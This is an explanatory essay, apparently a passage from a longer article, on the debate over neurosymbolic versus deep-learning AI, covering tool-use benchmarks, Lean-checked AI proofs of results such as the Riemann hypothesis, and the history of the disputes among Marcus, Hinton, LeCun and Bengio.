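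His earlier texts don't support the simple version of this charge, that he only recently began to use the word "hybrid" loosely. In 2018 he already called deep learning "one tool among many", and in 2020 he counted Google Search and a robot hand as hybrids.

One of his predictions from 2024 is harder to defend. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) praised DeepMind's mathematics systems and predicted that generative AI, led by ChatGPT, "will soon flame out", though not disappear completely. Less than two years later, he gave the label "biggest advance" to a product built around a generative language model. He correctly expected more hybrids, but he was wrong to expect the technology behind chatbots to fade as those hybrids arrived.

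Marcus says that only the first of the four parts he set out in 2020, the hybrid architecture, has come to pass, and he doesn't claim that Claude Code completes his programme. He calls neurosymbolic AI "just the starting point". Belle and Marcus think large models still have difficulty with reliable symbolic reasoning. Marcus has also denied on X that he sees the companies' use of harnesses as a failure.

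But his praise for Claude Code creates a problem for the other three parts: knowledge, reasoning and cognitive models. If a loop of ordinary code and a set of tools were enough to produce the biggest advance since the LLM, those parts were less urgent than he thought. If the code and tools weren't enough, much of the credit belongs to the language model, and Claude Code isn't "better because it is neurosymbolic".

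### Better tools or better models?

Marcus gives no measurements of Claude Code with a weaker harness, or of its harness with a weaker model. Other comparisons give some idea of the sizes involved. The AI companies published these scores in 2025:

| Model | Test | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | AIME 2025, a school mathematics contest | 88.9% | 98.4% |
| o4-mini | AIME 2025 | 92.7% | 99.5% |
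| o3 | Humanity's Last Exam, questions written by experts | 20.3% | 24.9% |
| Grok 4 | Humanity's Last Exam | 25.4% | 38.6% |

Python was the only tool o3 had on the mathematics contest, and it removed about six in seven of the model's errors. This large effect supports Marcus, but the contest suits programs well because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and a program can often find it by trying all the possibilities. On Humanity's Last Exam the models could also search the web, so part of the gain came from looking things up.

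Better models had already raised scores more than adding Python later did. Without tools, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems on the 2024 contest, and o1, the company's first reasoning model, solved 74 percent.

Experiments on coding agents separate the two contributions more clearly. In 2024 John Yang, Carlos Jimenez and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench benchmark. When the model was given the relevant files and had to write its fix in a single response, it solved 2.7 percent. With a plain command line, which let it run code and explore the files, it solved 11 percent. A harness with commands designed for language models raised this to 18 percent.

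The same research group later built a minimal harness, about a hundred lines of Python that give the model little more than a command line. With this harness and a different selection of problems, GPT-4o solved about 22 percent, and Claude Opus 4.5, released a year later, solved about 74 percent.

Removing the command line hurt performance badly, designing a better harness helped moderately, and replacing the model while keeping the harness simple helped enormously. These results are hard to reconcile with Marcus's claim that Claude Code is better because of its symbolic code and not because of scaling. But they don't show that scaling alone is responsible, because newer models also differ in their training, which now includes practice with tools, and some had seen SWE-bench problems beforehand. A company can reward a model during training whenever its code passes a set of tests, and running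 tests is a symbolic process. Some of the network's apparent improvement may therefore have come from symbolic checks that are no longer part of the finished product.

### Lean at the Olympiad

Mathematics is a better test than software because there is a clear difference between finding a proof with the proof assistant Lean, which is symbolic, and finding one without it.

In AlphaProof, which DeepMind presented in 2024, Lean took part at every step. A network proposes a move, Lean carries it out, and the network sees what remains to prove. Suppose the system has to show that the square of any even number n is even:

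1. The network proposes writing n as 2k. Lean accepts this and states the new goal, to find a whole number m with (2k)² = 2m.
2. The network proposes m = k². Lean rejects it, because (2k)² is 4k² and not 2k².
3. The network proposes m = 2k². Lean confirms the equation, and nothing remains to prove.

Lean also supplied the training signal, since DeepMind used reinforcement learning to strengthen the choices that led to valid proofs. So AlphaProof is a hybrid by a fairly strict standard, even though its network chose the proof steps. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad it solved three of the six problems, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth. Together they earned 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean, and the system took up to three days on some of them, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

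A year later, general language models did better without Lean. An advanced version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems within the contestants' time limit, reading the questions and writing the proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI said its model used no tools. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean, also solved five.

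This result is the best single piece of evidence against the idea that hard reasoning needs a separate symbolic component. The networks may still have reasoned with symbols, having learned to manipulate them internally. Neither Google nor OpenAI fully described how it trained its models, so Lean may also have helped in training. But during the contest itself, a system with Lean solved no more problems than the systems without it.

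### What did Lean do in 2026?

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Its models had worked for an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) asked whether the model wrote each proof in one go and Lean verified it afterwards, or whether the two worked back and forth. He thought the system could be a real step towards AGI or just "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data in a verifiable domain".

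Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explains in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that only about 45 percent of the papers in OpenAI's release came with any Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, settles a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. So OpenAI published no Lean proof of the main result for most of these papers, though Lean may still have played a part in training or behind the scenes. OpenAI has since had to retract three papers without Lean code because they contained a sign error, which shows why checking proofs in Lean is useful.

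Buzzard also points out that Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. He gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Somebody has to compare the formal statement with the intended one.

#### Fermat and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

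The 2026 project that best fits Marcus's description of a hybrid is the translation of a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, which a team of Claude agents carried out in August. Anthropic used a new harness in which the agents wrote formal statements, checked one another's statements and proved them. They worked largely on their own for eleven days and produced 13 million lines. People sometimes commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line goal. The agents did the work itself in Lean, rather than using it only to check a finished proof. The project produced no new mathematics, and Anthropic says that the novelty lay in the verification.

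The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October followed the opposite pattern. Anthropic's model produced 14 million tokens of output to find the core algorithm, and the company's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* doesn't mention Lean in its account of the discovery, only in stating that the result "has been formalized in Lean 4". According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), Anthropic's paper adds that AI models wrote the Lean proof and other copies of the same models reviewed it. Lean checked the logic, and neural networks judged whether the formal proof matched the printed one.

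OpenAI's separate refutation had a similar mismatch between the paper and its Lean code. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result but gives a weaker bound on the running time than the paper does, though one still strong enough to refute the hypothesis. Szeider also calculated that the algorithm behind the paper's main bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could hold an input large enough to show the improvement, so the model could only have confirmed that it was on the right track with a proof, not by running the program.

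#### The Riemann hypothesis

Lean mattered most in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. A version in ordinary prose had run past 250,000 pages. Maier notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain the whole argument.

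A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran an independently written checker over the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend and found no errors.

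Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that it depended heavily on Lean, on Mathlib and on Alpöge's guidance. Mathlib holds more than two million lines of mathematics that people formalized over many years. It gives Marcus a better argument than print.ts does, because in 2020 he asked for a large store of explicit, general statements that a machine can reason with, and people have built one for mathematics.

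*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a note by Alpöge that supports Marcus about the human guidance. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting, and he steered Claude to the right place to try them. But he credits Claude with the decisive step, a suggestion about how long a chain of constructions should be, and says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He describes the formalization as something he and Claude "also" did.

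Lean can't propose such a step, so the leading ideas seem to have come from Alpöge and the neural network. Lean may still have been necessary, because in an argument this long a single false lemma could ruin everything built on it, and Lean could catch a mistake that no reader would. Alpöge's note doesn't show how often the errors Lean found changed the course of the work. Marcus had asked the same question about OpenAI's papers in October.

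The human guidance was specific to this project. According to a *Quanta* report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge worked with Claude for months, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory, which he describes as brute force by a special-purpose system that didn't generalize to much else. The comparison works for Lean and Mathlib, which are of little use in medicine or business, but not for Claude, a general language model that people also use to write software. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. He and Marcus both think success depends on having something to check answers against, but they disagree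 about how much valuable work can be checked this way.

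## How have participants and historians described the dispute since 2012?

Marcus and his opponents also disagree about the history of their dispute. Marcus says the leaders of deep learning tried to banish symbols and later adopted them without admitting it. Many deep-learning researchers say symbolic AI lost to methods that made better use of data and computing power. Other observers see the two sides slowly converging, or think they never disagreed about much.

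### Did deep learning's leaders shut out symbols?

Marcus gave his account of the dispute in a 2022 Noema article, using as an epigraph a line from George Orwell's *1984* about a state that rewrites its own past. He wrote that in the 2010s symbol manipulation was "a dirty word among deep learning proponents".

His most colorful example is "Aetherial Symbols", a talk Hinton gave at Stanford in 2015. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light waves traveled through an invisible aether because they assumed that every wave needs a medium. Hinton thought believers in symbols were making a similar mistake by assuming that, because people take in and produce sentences, something like sentences must lie in between. He thought the thing in between is a large pattern of neural activity, which a network can represent as a vector, or list of numbers.

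Marcus spoke at the same workshop. In his Nautilus essay, he recalls asking Hinton at the coffee break whether Hinton's proposal was really a neural version of a stack, a standard symbolic device. By his account, Hinton told him to go away. That was rude, but the organizers had invited Marcus to speak, so the exchange is poor evidence that anybody shut him out.

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton ended their 2015 review of deep learning in *Nature* by calling for new paradigms to "replace rule-based manipulation of symbolic expressions by operations on large vectors". Marcus calls this an attack on symbols. He doesn't quote the sentence before it, which predicts that major progress will come from systems that combine representation learning with complex reasoning. The three men wanted machines to reason, but by a different mechanism. Still, "replace" leaves little room for a hybrid, and it makes it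 hard to believe LeCun's statement, in his 2022 essay with Browning, that everyone in deep learning agrees on the need for symbol manipulation. Manning, who often sides with LeCun, asked whether that had been true a decade earlier, or was true even in 2022.

Marcus also quotes Hinton telling *Technology Review* in November 2020 that "Deep learning is going to be able to do everything". In the interview, Hinton added that this would take "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs". His claim therefore included ideas that nobody had had yet, which makes it less dismissive than it looks in Marcus's article, and also nearly impossible to refute.

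The most serious charge is about money. According to the Nautilus essay, Hinton told European Union leaders that investing further in symbol manipulation would be a huge mistake, like investing in combustion engines when electric cars had arrived. Marcus doesn't name a grant that anyone lost as a result.

All this is good evidence of contempt, but showing suppression would require more, such as good papers that reviewers rejected because they contained symbols. The survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* offers a partial test. It covered leading AI conferences from 2011 on and found only a few dozen original papers on hybrids, while NeurIPS, one of those conferences, accepted about 1,900 papers in 2020 alone. Hybrids could get published, but they were very rare, and the count doesn't show whether reviewers rejected them or few people wrote them. The survey found no papers in one of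 Kautz's categories, networks that call on a symbolic reasoner. Tool-using language models have since made that design common, so Marcus has a good case that the field neglected it.

Connectionists tell much the same story about themselves, and each side remembers most clearly the years when the other had the funding. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) describes the symbolic movement as having "mocked and ostracized" neural networks, and Olazaran's history of the perceptron controversy documents some of this treatment.

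### Bengio and Marcus in Montreal

Bengio and Marcus debated in Montreal on 23 December 2019. They agreed that the neural networks of the time generalized poorly beyond their training distribution, and that machines needed to get better at reasoning and understanding causes. Neither thought larger networks would be enough, and both accepted that a learner needs some built-in assumptions.

Marcus and Bengio differed over the remedy. Marcus wanted to combine neural networks with symbol-manipulating machinery and a good deal of innate structure. Bengio hoped to get the same abilities within deep learning, from a few very general assumptions. Marcus reports that Bengio explicitly denied the need for symbol manipulation.

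They also meant different things by "deep learning". Bengio thought Marcus was criticizing the plain layered networks of the 1990s, although newer ones had attention and memory. LeCun joined in that week and defined deep learning as building networks of adjustable modules and training them on examples with gradient-based methods. That definition covers almost anything a network might learn to do, including binding variables, which Marcus would count as a success for symbols.

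Bengio had described his programme at NeurIPS earlier that month. He took its name from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Bengio said that deep learning was good at the first and should now be extended to the second. Marcus would have agreed with his goals, which included systematic generalization, knowledge in small reusable pieces, and the ability to handle variables and instances. Bengio wanted to avoid what he saw as the faults of classical AI: poor learning, poor handling of uncertainty, and symbols with no connection to perception.

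In Bengio's proposal, attention selects a few variables at a time, as a person does when thinking "if I drop the ball, it will fall". The system stores its knowledge as many small pieces, each about a few variables. When the world changes, the system should have to revise only the affected pieces.

Bengio and his colleagues had worked out how this could help in learning about causes. Suppose A causes B, and each can take ten values. One learner models the pair as P(A) × P(B given A), and another as P(B) × P(A given B). Both can fit the data equally well. Then something changes how often each value of A occurs, without changing how A affects B. The first learner has to re-estimate only the 9 independent probabilities in P(A), while the second generally has to re-estimate all 99 of its own, 9 for P(B) and 90 for P(A given B). The first learner therefore needs less new data, and its faster adaptation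 is a clue that A is the cause.

Marcus thinks this programme "looks suspiciously like" an attempt to do what people had wanted symbols to do. In 2022 he cited as other signs of convergence that the deep-learning researcher Andrew Ng had signaled support for hybrids and that Sepp Hochreiter, who helped invent a widely used network for sequences, had called neurosymbolic AI the most promising approach to a broad AI.

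The two sides came closer on goals, but less so on mechanisms. Bengio and Marcus both found slow, deliberate reasoning missing from AI, but it was developed in a way neither had recommended. The reasoning models that appeared from 2024 on are mostly ordinary transformers with extra reinforcement learning. Developers did not have to build in Bengio's small pieces of knowledge or Marcus's symbolic machinery, though these models now often use symbolic tools.

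### Who lost, and when?

People who believe that data and computing power defeated symbolic AI most often cite the image-sorting contest of 2012. The winning network, from Hinton's group, failed to put the right label among its top five guesses for about 15 percent of pictures, compared with about 26 percent for the runner-up. But the runner-up combined visual features designed by people with a classifier that learned from data, so it was not a symbolic program in Newell and Simon's sense.

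Retelling has simplified the story. In the "bitter lesson", Sutton criticized reliance on hand-crafted knowledge rather than symbols as such, and his chess example, Deep Blue, won mainly by search. The *Nature* feature republished by Scientific American instead describes the lesson as being about symbolic methods losing to data and computing power, and says that early chess programs lost to ones "simply fed lots of game data".

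Cardon and colleagues used citations to trace the two traditions over time. In February 2018 they searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for terms typical of each side. Terms like "perceptron" and "deep learning" returned 106,278 connectionist publications, and terms like "expert system", "theorem prover" and "Lisp" returned 65,522 symbolic ones. For each period they compared how many publications from each group other researchers had cited. Connectionist work led in the early years, symbolic work from roughly the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and connectionist work since then.

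If that is right, symbolic AI lost its academic lead before networks had huge datasets or fast graphics chips, some twenty years ahead of the 2012 contest. The computing power of the 2010s can explain how large the connectionist lead became, but not how it began. Disappointment with expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, was probably a bigger cause of the initial shift.

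However, the method has no category for hybrids, so the comparison can show only one side gaining on the other. "Tree search" is one of the symbolic search terms, and "deep neural network" is one of the connectionist ones. DeepMind's first paper on AlphaGo has both in its title, so it would count for both sides.

Cardon and colleagues also mapped the hundred authors cited most often in 27,656 publications that mention "artificial intelligence", linking authors who often appear in the same reference lists. A clustering program found two groups in this network. This suggests that the two camps were real communities with different reading habits, not just a product of Marcus's rhetoric.

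They themselves interpret deep learning as the revival of an older idea of what a machine should do. In the 1940s and 1950s, researchers in cybernetics imagined an inductive machine that would work out rules from examples, whereas a symbolic program is given the rules and works out answers. On this reading, deep-learning researchers did more to change the question that symbolic AI researchers had asked than to answer it better.

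### Magpies and modelers

Kaelbling, the roboticist who criticized Cyc, told *Nature* that arguments over which view is right are a distraction. "I'm a magpie", she said. "I'll do anything that makes my robots better."

This is sensible advice for building robots, and the people who built the most successful hybrids followed it. It doesn't settle whether the human mind manipulates symbols, because a robot that works well isn't evidence of how people think. Even a researcher willing to borrow from any approach has to decide what to try first. A student with three years of funding can't try everything, and will choose partly based on what the field believes.

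Guest and Martin distinguish two kinds of connectionism, one from before about 2010 and one from after, when deep networks became practical for many scientists. They offer this distinction as a reason why the two sides so often misunderstand each other. They consider networks only as scientific models of the mind and brain, not as engineering.

Classical connectionists used models to explore what a theory implies. McClelland wrote in 2009 that a good fit to the data never means that a model is the true explanation. Modern connectionists aim for prediction. The neuroscientist Josh McDermott says that science aims "to be able to predict what systems are going to do", and another researcher equates understanding a phenomenon with predicting all the explainable variance in the data.

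This distinction helps in understanding Marcus's work. His experiments in the 1990s addressed a classical question, whether a certain kind of network could explain how people copy a word they have never heard. A language model that can copy any word succeeds by the modern standard, but the classical question stays open until somebody shows that people copy words the same way.

The two periods are less distinct than their labels make them sound, though. Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network became famous in 1986 largely because its errors matched those of children, so fit to data mattered then too. Guest and Martin also characterize each period through statements by individual researchers, whose contemporaries might have said something different.

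### Counting neurosymbolic papers

Researchers who work on hybrids describe the years since 2020 as a boom. In *Neuro-Symbolic AI in 2024*, Colelough and Regli (2025) found 957 publications on Google Scholar since 1970, including 53 from 2020 and 236 from 2023.

The trend is probably real, but the numbers depend heavily on the search. *Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024), another review, also used Google Scholar, but with slightly different search terms and a narrower scope, and counted only 55 papers for 2023. It also found rapid growth after 2020. Some of the growth may come from relabeling, since authors who once called their work "differentiable reasoning" or "program synthesis" now have a reason to call it neurosymbolic. Even the higher count is very small compared with the number of deep learning papers.

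Colelough and Regli say they consider symbolic AI essential and neurosymbolic AI the best way forward, but their detailed results are less favorable to the field. After removing duplicates and irrelevant papers, they had 392 candidates and could find public code for only 167. They excluded nine of those on closer reading. Of the remaining 158, 63 percent dealt with learning and inference but only 28 percent with explainability and trustworthiness, which advocates often name as the main advantage of symbols. Only one project, AlphaGeometry, combined all four main research areas they had defined.

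### What did 475 AI researchers think?

The most quoted evidence about opinion in the field comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. AAAI (2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 people who responded, about 20 percent were students. Some 67 percent worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research, and 53 percent were in North America. These results bear on the dispute:

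| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How likely is "scaling up current AI approaches" to produce AGI? | 76% unlikely or very unlikely |
| What is the minimum percentage of symbolic techniques needed for human-level reasoning? | 61.8% of respondents said 50% or more (including 24.8% who said 75% or more); 38.2% said 25% or less |
| How important is it to integrate learning and reasoning? | 76.9% chose 6 or 7 on a scale of 7 |
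| What must a process have to count as reasoning? | 37.4% included guaranteed correctness; 23.7% included a formal system and solver |

The second question is given here in the report's paraphrase. It would be odd in any wording, because nobody can measure what percentage of a system is symbolic. A language model that calls a Python interpreter might be 1 percent symbolic by computing time and 90 percent by lines of code. The answers are best read as a rough indication of whether respondents think symbols matter a lot or a little.

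Only slightly more than 55 percent of respondents, about 260 people, chose to answer the questions on reasoning, so the 61.8 percent who wanted at least half the techniques to be symbolic were about 160 people. Of those who answered, 79 percent said that reasoning was relevant to their own research. In its chapter on robots and other embodied AI, the report warns readers to keep in mind the bias that comes from respondents selecting themselves, and this warning also applies to the questions on reasoning.

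The survey results partly reflect which field the respondents belong to, rather than what they know. AAAI dates from 1979, when symbolic methods dominated AI, and it has kept a strong following among people who work on logic, planning and search. A survey of researchers at a deep-learning conference might well have come out differently. But the respondents don't seem to be mainly logicians. Fewer than a quarter thought that reasoning requires a formal solver. When AAAI asked how to make AI more factual, new neural network architectures had the most support, with 73 percent rating them important or very important, just ahead of external fact-checking tools at 70 percent. The people who wrote the report seem to have found some of this disappointing, since they suggest a better effort to communicate the success of formal reasoning.

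Some of the answers have held up better than others. Four months after the report came out, two general language models reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad without a proof assistant. This is hard to reconcile with the view that human-level reasoning must be at least half symbolic, unless symbols that the networks had learned to handle internally also count.

But symbolic tools have become far more common. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, write that symbolic methods are "already central" to the development of frontier models. Solvers and proof checkers help the models answer questions and supply training signals. Marra and colleagues work on neurosymbolic AI, but much of what they describe is public knowledge.

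It is still unclear whether the 76 percent who doubted scaling were right, because they were asked about the "current" approaches of late 2024 or early 2025. Companies have since greatly expanded reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, which could be described as either scaling up a current approach or adding a new one. About 60 percent also disagreed that factuality or trustworthiness would soon be solved, and so far they have been right.

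### Rivalry, press and money

News coverage made the survey sound more decisive than it was. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* presented a question about all current AI approaches as one about language models, and generalized from 475 self-selected respondents to "most AI researchers". The *Nature* feature opens by saying that AAAI had asked whether neural networks alone would be enough for human-level intelligence, and that most members wanted "a heavy dose" of symbolic AI. But the survey's question about scaling didn't mention neural networks, and its question about symbols concerned only reasoning.

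Journalists also publicized the personal quarrel between Marcus and LeCun. In 2022 LeCun told the technology site ZDNet that Marcus "is not an AI person" but a psychologist who had never written a peer-reviewed paper on AI. Marcus replied that he had published several, many of them with Davis, a computer scientist in LeCun's department at New York University, and ZDNet posted a correction.

Marcus was also angry about credit. As one example of LeCun repeating him, he cited LeCun's remark that researchers had built a ladder but wanted to go to the moon, an image Marcus had used in *The New Yorker* in 2012. The example was weak because Marcus himself had called the image "an old parable", and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had compared symbolic AI to climbing a tree to reach the moon decades earlier.

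Some of this rivalry was about credit rather than symbols and networks. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of deep learning, also complained that LeCun had reused his ideas without citing him. Disputes over credit can make disagreements look larger than they are, and Marcus and LeCun might have presented their views as agreement had they been on better terms. By Marcus's own account, LeCun's plans in 2022 were "remarkably close" to the programme Marcus had published in 2020, which included common sense, reasoning and richer models of the world.

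Both men also had commercial ties. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta when he made these remarks. Marcus said in the *Gary Marcus* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019 that he had just founded Robust AI with the roboticist Rodney Brooks to work on physical and psychological reasoning. Such ties give people reasons to defend a position in public, though they don't make anybody's argument wrong. Guest and Martin see a wider conflict of interest because the technology industry funds scientists who study neural networks, often using models whose code and training data are secret.

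The industry has put far more money into ever larger neural networks than into neurosymbolic AI, although IBM backs the latter as a path to AGI. Marra and colleagues advise academics not to compete with companies for the next "killer app", because companies have so much more data and computing power. They recommend that academics work instead on foundations and on problems where accuracy isn't the only goal, such as safety, certification and low energy use.
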